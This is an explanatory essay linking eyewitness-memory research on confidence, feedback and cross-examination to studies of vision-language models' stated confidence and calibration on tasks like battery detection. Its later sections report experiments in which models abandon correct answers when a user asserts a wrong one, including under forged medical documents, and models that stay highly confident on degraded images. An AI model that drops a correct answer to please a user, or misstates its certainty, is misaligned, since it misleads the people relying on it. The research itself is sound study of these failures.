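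In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed 842 children and 213 adults a theft through a virtual-reality headset, to make the experience more realistic. The two thieves were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw two lineups, one with a culprit and one without. When children identified a suspect with the highest confidence, they were right about 56% of the time. Adults picked someone with the highest confidence only eight times in 426 lineups, and all eight choices were wrong.

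This is strong evidence against trusting a young child's confidence, but it leaves the question mostly open for adults. Memory was very weak in every group, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66, and the longer view did not significantly improve it. The headset may have made the faces less clear than in real life, or the second thief and the surroundings may have distracted people.

Moore and colleagues list other exceptions, including slow decisions, poor ability to recognise faces and a delay of only ten minutes before the lineup. However, they count any accuracy below 95% as an exception. Highly confident children in an earlier study with good viewing conditions would also be exceptions by that standard, since they were right 87% of the time at ages 4 to 6 and 91% at ages 7 to 9. A juror might still find identifications with that accuracy useful.

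Larger experiments could settle part of the dispute. Researchers need roughly 50 high-confidence identifications of suspects to distinguish 95% accuracy from 85%. At the rate observed at 20 metres in Lockamyeir's experiment, this would take more than 3,000 participants at that distance alone. The experiments should also let people who did not see the face well decline the lineup, as real witnesses often do.

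But no experiment can show how often real witnesses have memories this weak. To find out, police would need to record the viewing conditions and each witness's first statement of confidence in many cases, so that researchers could compare these records with DNA or other evidence that later settles who was guilty. For now, the evidence supports trusting an adult's high confidence after a wide range of ordinary views, but not after a view so poor that most witnesses can do little better than guess.

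### Why police must record confidence at once

Jennifer Thompson looked at photographs of suspects for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. She said, "I think this is the guy". After encouragement from the police she became more confident, and at the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first saw his photograph.

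Wells and Bradfield (1998) showed that feedback can cause this kind of false recollection. In these experiments, a researcher tells witnesses who have picked an innocent person something like "Good, you identified the suspect", then asks how confident they were when they made the choice. A later review found that such comments raised the confidence witnesses remembered having by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average witness above about 84% of those who received no feedback. Most witnesses denied that the comment had influenced them, but it had affected them as much as it affected the others.

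Confirming feedback raises confidence more when the identification was wrong than when it was correct, so it makes confidence a poorer guide to accuracy. It also leads witnesses to report that they had a better view and paid closer attention. A single comment can therefore improve a witness's standing on three of the five *Manson* criteria.

The officer may give feedback without noticing. In an experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001), some lineup administrators falsely believed that the culprit was in a particular position. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators did not believe this. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect cannot give this kind of feedback.

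Police should not ask for confidence too early either. Officers at a crime scene often ask witnesses whether they could recognise the culprit again. *Postdictive confidence (but not predictive confidence) predicts eyewitness memory accuracy* (Nguyen, Abed and Pezdek, 2018) tested such predictions in two experiments with 389 people. Participants studied 20 faces and predicted after each one whether they would recognise it. They then saw 40 faces, half of them new, and said whether they recognised each one and how confident they were.

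When participants were nearly sure that they would recognise a face, they later did so only about 64% of the time. When they were completely confident that they had just recognised one, they were right 85% of the time in one experiment and 93% in the other. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the predictions covered only faces that did appear again. But when the researchers compared the two ratings on the same faces, confidence after the test was still a much better guide to accuracy than the prediction, which participants made before they had a test face to compare with their memory.

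### What the speed of the decision adds

Witnesses who choose quickly are also more likely to be right, probably because a strong memory makes one face stand out. Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, measured speed and confidence in four experiments. In the first of the three main experiments, the accuracy of suspect identifications ranged from 64% to 96% across three levels of confidence, but only from 78% to 91% across three levels of speed. In the last, accuracy ranged from 69% to 93% across levels of confidence and from 76% to 79% across levels of speed.

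Witnesses who were both fast and highly confident were the most accurate, so police gain something by recording both speed and confidence. When witnesses rejected the whole lineup, confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy, and speed was almost no guide.

The participants were students who judged dozens of faces in a row, so the exact times mean little for a witness to one crime. The time that best separates good decisions from bad ones also varies. In an earlier study, it was 13 seconds when the lineup came immediately and 36 seconds when it came 15 minutes later.

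### What the relation between confidence and accuracy depends on

Carolyn Semmler and colleagues proposed an explanation for why high confidence can remain accurate after a poor view. They suggest that witnesses know their view was poor and therefore require a stronger match before they say they are sure. In the signal detection model, a match of strength x is

$$L(x) = e^{\,d' x - d'^2/2}$$

times as likely to come from the culprit as from an innocent person. Suppose a witness expresses high confidence only when this ratio is at least 20. With a good memory (d′ = 2.5), that requires a match of about 2.45. With a weak one (d′ = 1), it requires about 3.5. If the police show witnesses 100,000 guilty suspects and 100,000 innocent ones, one at a time, the model predicts these high-confidence identifications:

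| Memory and required match | Guilty suspects | Innocent suspects | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good memory, 2.45 | 52,000 | 710 | 99% |
| Weak memory, still 2.45 | 7,350 | 710 | 91% |
| Weak memory, raised to 3.5 | 620 | 23 | 96% |

The viewing-distance study fits this account. As the distance grew, people required a stronger match before expressing high confidence, even though they became slightly more willing to pick someone. But this adjustment cannot work when memory is almost useless. At a d′ of 0.29, as in Lockamyeir's experiment at 20 metres, the required match would exceed 10 standard deviations, which practically never happens. Anyone still highly confident at that distance has not raised the requirement enough, which helps explain why many of them were wrong.

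The children in the virtual-reality experiment seem not to have adjusted their confidence to match their weak memory. Memory was weak in every age group, but those aged 5 to 8 expressed the highest level of confidence in 32% of their decisions, compared with 11% at ages 9 to 13 and 4% among adults. Young children are generally overconfident, and they may not know what makes a face hard to remember.

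Adults can misjudge their own memory too. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which easy or difficult questions before a lineup changed what witnesses believed about their memory, but not how well they could recognise the culprit. A person's confidence is therefore a good guide only if it rises and falls with the strength of the match, and if the person realises when the view was poor and becomes less confident.

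## What a model's stated confidence shows, and how to calibrate it

A vision-language model will also give a confidence level if a user asks. Suppose a recycling plant uses one to check stills from a camera above its conveyor belt for batteries, which can start fires. For one still, the model's answer is "Yes, 95% sure." The plant can't use the curve for human witnesses to interpret that number, because a model's confidence may not depend on how clear the picture is. Instead, the plant has to choose which kind of confidence to measure and then compare the model's answers with the truth.

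### Written confidence, token probability and agreement

Written confidence is a number that the model writes with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 50 means a coin flip. Any model that answers in text can give such a number. But the model produces the number the same way it produces the rest of its text, so it may write 95 mostly because people often write 95.

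Token probability is the probability a model gives each token of its answer as it writes. If it gives "yes" 72% and "no" 8%, with the rest spread over other words, its confidence in "yes" is 72 divided by 80, or 90%. For longer answers, researchers average the probabilities of all the tokens, but this average partly measures word choice, because a model may split its probability between "battery" and "cell" when either would be correct. Companies don't always disclose these probabilities. Of the six proprietary models tested in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026), only two provided them.

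Agreement is the share of repeated answers that are the same. If the plant asks about one still ten times, each in a new conversation, and the model says yes nine times, the agreement is 90%. This works with any model whose answers vary, but it costs ten times as much as asking once, and all ten answers may contain the same error.

### Scoring the model on 400 labelled stills

The plant collects 400 stills like those it will use, 200 with a battery and 200 without, and has its staff label them. It asks the model about each still and requests a written confidence. Suppose the model only ever writes 60%, 80% or 95%:

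| Written confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |
| 80% | 130 | 100 | 77% | 69–83% |
| 60% | 70 | 40 | 57% | 45–68% |

This table presents a confidence-accuracy curve. The last column gives intervals that allow for chance. If the plant repeated the test many times with new stills, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true accuracy. The model is overconfident when it states 95% confidence, because even the top of the interval is below that. In the other two groups, the gap between confidence and accuracy could easily be due to chance.

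Calibration error summarises the gaps in one number. If a group has n answers out of a total of N, an accuracy of a and an average confidence of c, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{n}{N}\,\lvert a - c \rvert$$

For the plant's model it is 0.04, so confidence and accuracy differ by four percentage points on average. The Brier score instead looks at each answer separately:

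$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here c is the confidence in an answer, and o is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the plant's model scores 0.147.

A low calibration error doesn't make confidence useful. A model that wrote 80% for every still and was right 80% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the plant decide which answers to check. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.160. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.69 for the plant's model and 0.5 for the model that always writes 80%.

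The simplest way to calibrate a model is to replace each stated confidence with the measured accuracy of its group, so that 95% becomes 90%. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a study of reasoning and agent tasks, found that this kind of correction cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration error from 0.076 to 0.004. But it also lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.58, probably because it erased the differences within each group. A user who wants to check the most doubtful answers first should sort them by the original numbers.

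### What "95% sure" means when batteries are rare

Half of the labelled stills show a battery, but on the real belt it may be one in a hundred. Suppose that of the 200 stills with a battery, 90 received the answer "yes, 95% sure", and that of the 200 without one, ten did. The rates are 45% and 5%. The formula from the gate-camera example, which is a form of Bayes' rule, gives the share of these answers that are correct. With b again standing for the base rate,

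$$P(\text{battery} \mid \text{"yes, 95\% sure"}) = \frac{0.45\,b}{0.45\,b + 0.05\,(1-b)}$$

If the rates for "no, 95% sure" are the reverse (5% with a battery and 45% without), the results are:

| Stills that show a battery | "Yes, 95% sure" is correct | "No, 95% sure" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. When 100 of 10,000 stills show a battery, it answers "yes, 95% sure" 540 times, and only 45 of those answers are correct. The model can't correct for this on its own because it answers about one still at a time and its input doesn't show how rare batteries are.

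The 8% figure is uncertain because it depends on only ten false alarms. The true rate of confident false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%, which would put the figure anywhere from about 14% down to about 5%. The plant can narrow this range with little effort by labelling more stills without batteries, since most of its stills have none.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) shows how a test's mix of questions affects its result. It asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, yes-or-no questions about what two people in a conversation both knew. In one version of the test, the model's average token probability was 93%. Its calibration error was 0.06 on questions where the right answer was yes and 0.48 where it was no. The overall error was 0.17, but it would have been much higher if more of the right answers had been no.

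### Confidence on degraded images

The plant's table also assumes that new pictures will be as clear as the labelled ones. Witnesses partly adjust for a poor view by expressing high confidence less often. If a model's confidence does not fall when the picture gets worse, more of its most confident answers will be wrong.

In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (March 2026), Du, Wang and colleagues used an image encoder to find the most important parts of each picture, then added more and more noise there. They calculated the model's confidence from the token probabilities across the whole response. As the noise increased, accuracy fell sharply but confidence hardly changed.

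They also published figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, on mathematics problems with diagrams. Adding noise to the picture lowered the model's confidence score by 0.32 and covering part of the picture lowered it by 0.24, while changing the viewpoint or pixelating the picture raised it by about 0.1. The score isn't a percentage, but these changes were small compared with the drops of 0.86 to 1.39 after training that targeted this problem. Part of the result may come from how they measured confidence. Many words in a response to a mathematics problem are predictable whatever the picture shows, so averaging over every word hides doubt about the few that depend on the picture.

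Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small open models a simpler task, naming the food in 100 photographs by choosing from four options. Ferdous then blurred, compressed, darkened or otherwise degraded the photographs. On the darkest version, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give. The model's average written confidence was still 87%, and it stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. The prompt included worked examples, which may have encouraged the model to repeat similar numbers.

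Token probability detected the model's errors better than written confidence did until the pictures became very dark. With strong glare, the model made 13 errors in 100 answers, and the AUROC was 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for written confidence. In the darkest photographs, the AUROC for token probability fell to 0.62, and its interval included chance level. Some of Ferdous's other results are less reliable than they look, because the model made only one error on clear photographs.

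Larger models can have the same problem. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), corrupting Gemini 2.5's inputs lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 70.5% but its token confidence only from 99.7% to 98.5%. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. When the researchers corrupted text, video and sound together, the share of wrong answers that four models rated "high" rose from 17% to 32%.

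Some evidence suggests that newer leading models are better at anticipating how a poor image will affect their accuracy. Before a model answered any questions, Kim and Moon showed it examples at each level of degradation and asked how accurate it expected to be. As a benchmark, they used the average drop in accuracy of other models. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted drops that were only two or three points further from their actual drops than the benchmark was, compared with 15 points for the average open model. These predictions concern average accuracy, so they don't show whether a model can recognise which of its answers are wrong.

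If a lamp above the belt fails, the model may therefore keep writing "95% sure" while its accuracy falls sharply. The plant can darken its 400 labelled stills in software, run them through the model again and find the brightness at which accuracy starts to fall. Software can then reject any darker still before it reaches the model. Correcting the confidence numbers won't replace this check. When Ferdous fitted a correction to clear photographs, calibration error on those photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002, but on the darkest ones it rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

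### Whether confidence reflects the reasoning before it

Many models write out a description of the picture and some reasoning before they answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) found that the confidence they state at the end barely reflects the description and reasoning, at least in open models with 4 or 8 billion weights.

Yang and colleagues replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer in a response with an alternative, and recorded the probability that the model then gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10. They measured the change in these probabilities with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For example, if a model gives a 90% probability to a score of 9 and a 10% probability to a score of 8, and a new description changes these to 60% and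 40%, the divergence is about 0.09. They treated anything up to 0.1 as almost no change.

By that standard, Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence stayed almost unchanged in about 40% of comparisons when the description differed, and in only about 20% when the reasoning differed. The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because the alternative descriptions were rewordings that still fitted the picture and led to the same answer, so there was little reason for confidence to change.

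A second experiment avoids this weakness. The researchers paired good responses with versions that contained one error, such as a wrong colour or an arithmetic mistake. Confidence averaged only six points higher for the good version in the 4-billion-parameter model and eight points higher in the 8-billion one. Some of the errors were hard to notice, since another model asked to find the faulty version succeeded in only 72% to 76% of cases. But even a model that noticed only the errors this other model found should have lowered its confidence more.

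The models' confidence also changed little when they expressed doubt in their responses. About 22% of the responses from Qwen3-VL-4B contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Yang and colleagues measured confidence just before and just after each such phrase. In 78% of cases it changed by no more than two points, and it didn't tend to fall overall. A user who sees such doubts in a response should consider them separately, because they probably aren't reflected in the final number.

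### Training a model to give better numbers

Developers can train a model to match its confidence to its accuracy by penalising it with the Brier score. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on some kind of question. If it writes 95%, its average penalty is 0.183, and if it writes 80%, its average penalty is 0.160. Writing 80% gives the lowest possible average penalty, so the training favours stating confidence accurately.

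*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) added separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning. A model may misread a diagram and then calculate correctly, or the reverse, and a single score can't show which step is doubtful. The paper combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average is. Scores of 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning give 0.45 instead of 0.6.

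The researchers trained the score for seeing without labels showing which of the model's descriptions were correct. They hid 80% of the picture and measured how much the model's predictions for its description changed. A large change suggested that the description depended on the picture. They combined the size of the change with how concentrated the model's token probabilities were, and rewarded the model when its score for seeing matched the result.

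Training on 12,000 questions reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.10 across 13 tests and raised its accuracy from 52% to 73%. An earlier method with a single confidence score had already reached a calibration error of 0.17 and an accuracy of 70%, so much of the gain did not come from using separate scores. Splitting the score in two changed almost nothing by itself, and the error fell further only when the score for seeing had its own training signal.

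The training also helped when the picture was missing, a case where many models answer confidently. On questions that nobody could answer without the picture, the training lowered average confidence from 0.70 to 0.22 without it, but only from 0.93 to 0.83 with it. A model trained this way would be safer for the plant when an upload fails.

Xiao and colleagues tested only open models, with up to 30 billion weights. Yang and colleagues then found that the training had not tied confidence more closely to the reasoning. When they prevented models from using their own reasoning while writing down their confidence, average confidence rose by one or two points in the trained models and fell by four to eight in the untrained ones. The trained models may have learned which kinds of question they usually get wrong, without checking the particular response. That is useful, but it may fail on new kinds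 of question. On two tests of more general picture questions, the trained 4-billion-weight model had a slightly higher calibration error than the untrained one, although the 8-billion-weight model still improved.

The training by Du and colleagues made the model's confidence respond more to damaged pictures, but calibration error on the original pictures fell only from 0.65 to 0.62. A model's confidence can therefore change in the right direction when a picture is damaged and still be far too high.

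### How much the curve varies

Leading models' stated confidence is often better calibrated than that of small open models, but this depends on the model and the task. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of about 0.05 for the written confidence of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MMBench, a broad test of questions about pictures. GPT-4o's error was 0.06 on that test but 0.22 on the harder MMStar.

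The same comparison gives an error of 0.38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench. Dang and colleagues attribute this to severe overconfidence, but their other figures imply that the model answered about 88% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.12 of the 0.38. They recorded a confidence of 50% whenever a model failed to give one, which may account for much of the rest.

Evidence from newer leading models is mixed, and much of it doesn't involve pictures. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to match pictures of dogs, baskets and abstract shapes to people's descriptions, and found that written confidence often exceeded accuracy. On a question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right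 about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its stated confidence more and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. If the plant switched between these two models, "95% sure" would mean something different.

The best measure of confidence also differs between models. Token probability was better than written confidence in Ferdous's small model, but in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's token probability stayed at about 99.9% throughout a standard test, which made it useless for finding errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports an AUROC of 0.85 for written confidence and 0.75 for agreement across ten answers, so written confidence worked better and required less computation.

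Even a small change to the prompt can alter the curve. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, asking models to reason step by step pushed token confidence to almost 100% in six of the eight models, no matter how badly the researchers had corrupted the input. A plant that added "think step by step" to its prompt could stop getting low-confidence warnings without noticing any change in the answers.

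The plant can therefore use the confidence-accuracy method developed for witnesses, but it can't apply the human curve to a model. That curve depends on people's partial ability to recognise a poor view, which many of these models lack, and on lineups with a fairly high share of guilty suspects. The plant should measure a new curve whenever it changes the model, the task or the prompt, and apply Bayes' rule again whenever batteries become more or less common. Measuring a new curve is much easier than with witnesses, because the plant can run the same 400 labelled stills through each new version. It should add new stills from time to time, in case the belt or the lighting has changed since staff labelled the first set.

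## Cross-examination and repeated challenge

A fact-finder who doubts a report can also challenge it. In an American trial, after a witness testifies for one side, the other side's lawyer may cross-examine the witness and ask leading questions, which the first lawyer generally may not do. Legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The U.S. Supreme Court cited him in *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), where it trusted cross-examination to expose a doubtful identification.

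A cross-examiner can ask about the conditions of the observation, such as how far away the witness stood, or press the witness to revise the account. Answers about the conditions can help jurors even if the witness changes nothing. Pressure to revise helps only if witnesses give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Likewise, telling a model that it has misread a picture helps only if the model gives up wrong readings more readily than right ones.

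### Bringing out the conditions of the observation

Wise and colleagues explain that for questions about the conditions to work, the lawyer must know which conditions matter, and jurors must understand why and apply that knowledge to the case. In a survey they describe, American prosecutors answered 47% of questions about eyewitness evidence correctly and defence lawyers 78%, though the defence lawyers apparently did better partly because they distrust witnesses in general. Jurors' knowledge is also limited, and they have trouble using what they know.

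The user of a model can often skip such questions, because software can check directly whether the photograph arrived and how sharp it is.

### Talking children out of their answers

In 2003, Zajac and Hayne tested many lawyers' belief that a truthful witness has nothing to fear from cross-examination. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) describes the experiment. The researchers took children aged five and six on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked them to recall the visit and then asked four yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had tried on handcuffs. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether right or wrong. Much of the wording came from real trials. For example, the interviewer might say that the child hadn't really tried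 on handcuffs and that someone had told the child to say so.

Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, and their accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. This happened even to children whose first answers had all been right. Children aged nine and ten changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers, so their accuracy also fell.

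Later experiments suggest that the children still remembered the visit and that the pressure of cross-examination had changed their answers. Accuracy fell just as much when the cross-examination came within three days of the first interview. Repeating the original questions without pressure also lowered accuracy, but cross-examination lowered it several times as much. In another experiment, an adult who had been on the visit but had not interviewed the children asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and accuracy returned to its earlier level.

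Cross-examination can help when the first answer is a lie. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, researchers coached some children to report a misdeed they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen. More of these children told the truth under cross-examination than when the plain questions were repeated. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations. Whether it helps overall therefore depends partly on how many children have been coached, which a jury usually doesn't know.

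### Adults under cross-examination

Adults also change correct answers under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched in pairs and then discussed it, unaware that they had seen slightly different versions. Their first accounts were less accurate than those of students who watched alone. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister tried to change four points in each student's account. Sixteen of the 22 changed at least one, and accuracy fell by 26%. After cross-examination, the study found no difference in accuracy between the two groups, so the questioning had not distinguished the witnesses with contaminated memories from the others.

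In an experiment at the University of Warwick, adults watched a slideshow of a woman stealing from a university department and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about it. Three to five days later, 151 of them underwent a version of cross-examination, with questions about the same details that were mostly leading or full of negatives, as a cross-examiner's often are. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. But they had started with over three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so, going by the published counts, their accuracy fell from about 77% to 65%. Confusion over double negatives probably caused some of the changes.

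Some questions used a simpler challenge. When participants rejected a suggested detail, the computer told them most people had accepted it. They gave in about 28% of the time when their first answer was wrong and about 11% of the time when it was right.

### What a revised answer is worth

The value of a challenge as evidence depends on how these two rates compare. We can call their ratio the revision ratio:

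$$R = \frac{P(\text{revised} \mid \text{first answer wrong})}{P(\text{revised} \mid \text{first answer right})}$$

The odds that a changed answer was originally wrong equal the odds before the challenge multiplied by R. For the young children at the police station, R was about 1, so changing an answer was not evidence that the first one was wrong. For the adults at Warwick, R was about 1.7 across all the questions, and a change raised the chance that the first answer was wrong from 23% to 34%. For the simpler challenge, R was about 2.6.

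Suppose an insurer asks a model whether each of 1,000 photographs shows a cracked windscreen, and 800 of the answers are right. The insurer then tells the model that each answer is wrong. The table uses invented numbers to show how three imaginary models might respond.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers revised | 120 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Right answers revised | 80 of 800 | 360 of 800 | 480 of 800 |
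| Revision ratio, R | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of revised answers that were wrong at first | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| Share of unrevised answers that are wrong | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| Accuracy if the insurer accepts every revision | 84% | 62% | 44% |

Accepting the revisions improves accuracy only for model A. With yes-or-no questions, accepting revisions helps only if R is greater than the odds that a first answer is right, which are 4 to 1 here. A model that is more accurate to begin with therefore has to be more selective in its revisions for them to help.

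Challenging model B is still useful if the insurer checks the photograph whenever the model revises its answer. Staff would have to check 540 photographs, but they would find 180 of the 200 errors, and 96% of the remaining answers would be right. Challenging model C is a waste of time, because the answers it keeps are no more reliable than the ones it revises.

### When a user asserts a wrong answer

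Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured how often five models give up right answers about images. They used 462 questions from four datasets: clock faces, pathology images, mathematics problems with diagrams, and photographs from a test of racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it first answered correctly, which were 46% to 67% of the total. The user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: simply stating it, calling it a belief, claiming to be absolutely convinced of it, claiming to be an expert, or saying that everyone consulted agreed.

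In one version of the experiment, the user gave the wrong answer in the same message as the question, which is the kind of suggestion that can mislead a witness in a first interview. In the other, the user gave it in a second message, after the model had answered. The table shows the share of right answers that each model then changed to the user's wrong one.

| Model | Bare statement | Belief | Conviction | Expertise | Consensus | Average |
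|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 58% | 48% | 42% | 57% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 55% | 42% | 43% | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 68% | 37% | 24% | 47% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40% | 19% | 9% | 26% | 24% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 31% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 11% |

The plainest challenge did the most harm in four of the five models. "The answer is" followed by a wrong answer succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the user claimed to be absolutely convinced. Bare insistence was also the most misleading kind of pressure for the two strongest models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with false text. The difference between 52% and 24% suggests that the framing of the pressure matters a lot, although Islam and colleagues conclude that it matters less than the presence of pressure. A bare statement may succeed more often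 because it reads like a fact or an answer key, while "I am convinced" marks the claim as an opinion, which a model can dispute.

The researchers also tried three other wordings of each kind of pressure, putting the wrong answer in the same message as the question. Bare statements still did the most harm, averaging 60%, followed by claims of expertise at 46%. The other three kinds ranged from 28% to 34%, too close together to rank fully.

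Some models were less likely to accept the wrong answer if they had already given their own, while others were more likely to. Grok accepted it 37% of the time when it came with the question, but 11% of the time when Grok had answered first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering first raised the rate from 40% to 51%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

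Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, examined whether the way models process images could explain such differences. They challenged 12 small open models 76,800 times in total. Models gave in less often when their image encoders better predicted activity in the parts of the human brain that handle the first stages of vision (correlation −0.44). This may be a coincidence, because an ordinary significance test with only 12 models gives a p-value of about 0.15, and the researchers found no reliable link for the other brain regions they examined.

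### Lucky answers and the pathology questions

When challenged, the models abandoned their answers most often on the pathology questions. In the version with a second message, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 95.5% of its right answers to those questions, compared with 0.9% on the stereotype questions. Islam and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily reason its way out of an answer that depends on a fine-grained visual judgement.

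Luck probably contributed too. The pathology questions had yes-or-no answers, and Claude got only 94 of 150 right. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest with an even chance, about 60% of its right answers were lucky guesses. A model that was guessing can reasonably defer to someone who seems to know. But even if Claude abandoned every lucky guess, it must also have abandoned almost 90% of the answers it knew.

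Results for easier questions support this explanation. The models were less likely to reason their way towards the user's wrong answer on 126 questions that all five had first answered correctly. When the first message included the wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this 24% of the time on these questions, compared with 44% on all its retained questions. Gemini 3 Flash did it 6% of the time, compared with 18%.

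### Restoring the model's earlier reasoning

The five models write out reasoning before they answer. When a model's answer changed to the wrong one, its reasoning usually shifted the same way. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, Islam and colleagues took cases in which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced the reasoning it wrote under pressure with its correct reasoning from before the challenge. They kept the image and the user's wrong claim in the input, and the model wrote only a new final answer.

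This recovered 79.2% of 144 lost answers on the mathematics problems, but only 31.4% of 102 on the pathology questions. On the mathematics problems, Gemini and Grok recovered about 95% of their lost answers and GPT-5.4-Mini recovered half. The researchers conclude that on problems that need a long derivation, the changed reasoning produces the wrong answer.

This evidence would be stronger if we knew that the restored reasoning did not include the answer, since the model could otherwise have copied it. The low recovery rate in pathology shows that copying is not automatic, because a model can still go along with the user even when it has been given correct reasoning. The procedure is also not a remedy, because the researchers knew which reasoning was correct, and a user who knew that would not need to challenge the model.

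### Ten rounds of challenge and a forged prescription

A cross-examiner rarely stops after one question. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) challenged four small open models for up to ten rounds on 400 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. The user followed one of three scripts: merely insisting; citing a neighbour, then a nurse, then a doctor; or citing a growing number of radiologists. In half of the 19,200 conversations, the user also attached an image of a crudely forged prescription that gave the wrong answer as its diagnosis. The scan stayed in the input throughout.

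The models abandoned 80% of their 6,488 right answers when their instructions didn't mention that documents might be fake. The rate ranged from 54% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B, a model trained for medical use. About two thirds of the changes came in the first round, and almost all came within the first three. The conversations stopped at the first change, so they can't show whether a model would have returned to the right answer later.

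The forged document raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46% to 90% when the user merely insisted, but lowered it for Qwen3-VL-8B from 78% to 51% when the user cited radiologists. The researchers suggest that the document made Qwen3-VL-8B look at the scan again.

In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription as evidence while still giving the right answer, but in 40% of them it later changed that answer. The share was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A user who reads "the prescription does not change what the scan shows" should therefore still check whether the next answer agrees with the scan.

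### What these experiments can say about the revision ratio

Both experiments measure harm by reporting how often a model abandons a right answer. R can't be calculated from either one, because it also requires the rate at which the model revises wrong answers. A model that abandons half of its right answers might abandon nearly all of its wrong ones, and a challenge would then still be informative.

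The medical study did include questions that the models first got wrong, but the user followed the same scripts and so disputed the model's answer while asserting the same answer. Under this contradictory challenge, Qwen3-VL-8B switched to the right answer 47% of the time without the prescription and 70% with it. The model may have looked at the scan again, or it may have reacted to the hint that it was wrong and changed its answer, which is enough to make a wrong answer right on a yes-or-no question.

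The existing figures do limit R, because a model can't revise more than 100% of its wrong answers. R therefore can't exceed 1 divided by the revision rate among right answers. The limit is 1.004 for MedGemma-4B and 1.05 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the pathology questions, so a revision from either model is almost worthless as a sign of error. If Claude had also revised all of its wrong pathology answers, accepting its revisions would have cut its accuracy from 63% to about 40%. Grok revised 11% of its right answers, so its R could be as high as 9, but it could also be 1 or less.

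A user can measure R with labelled pictures:

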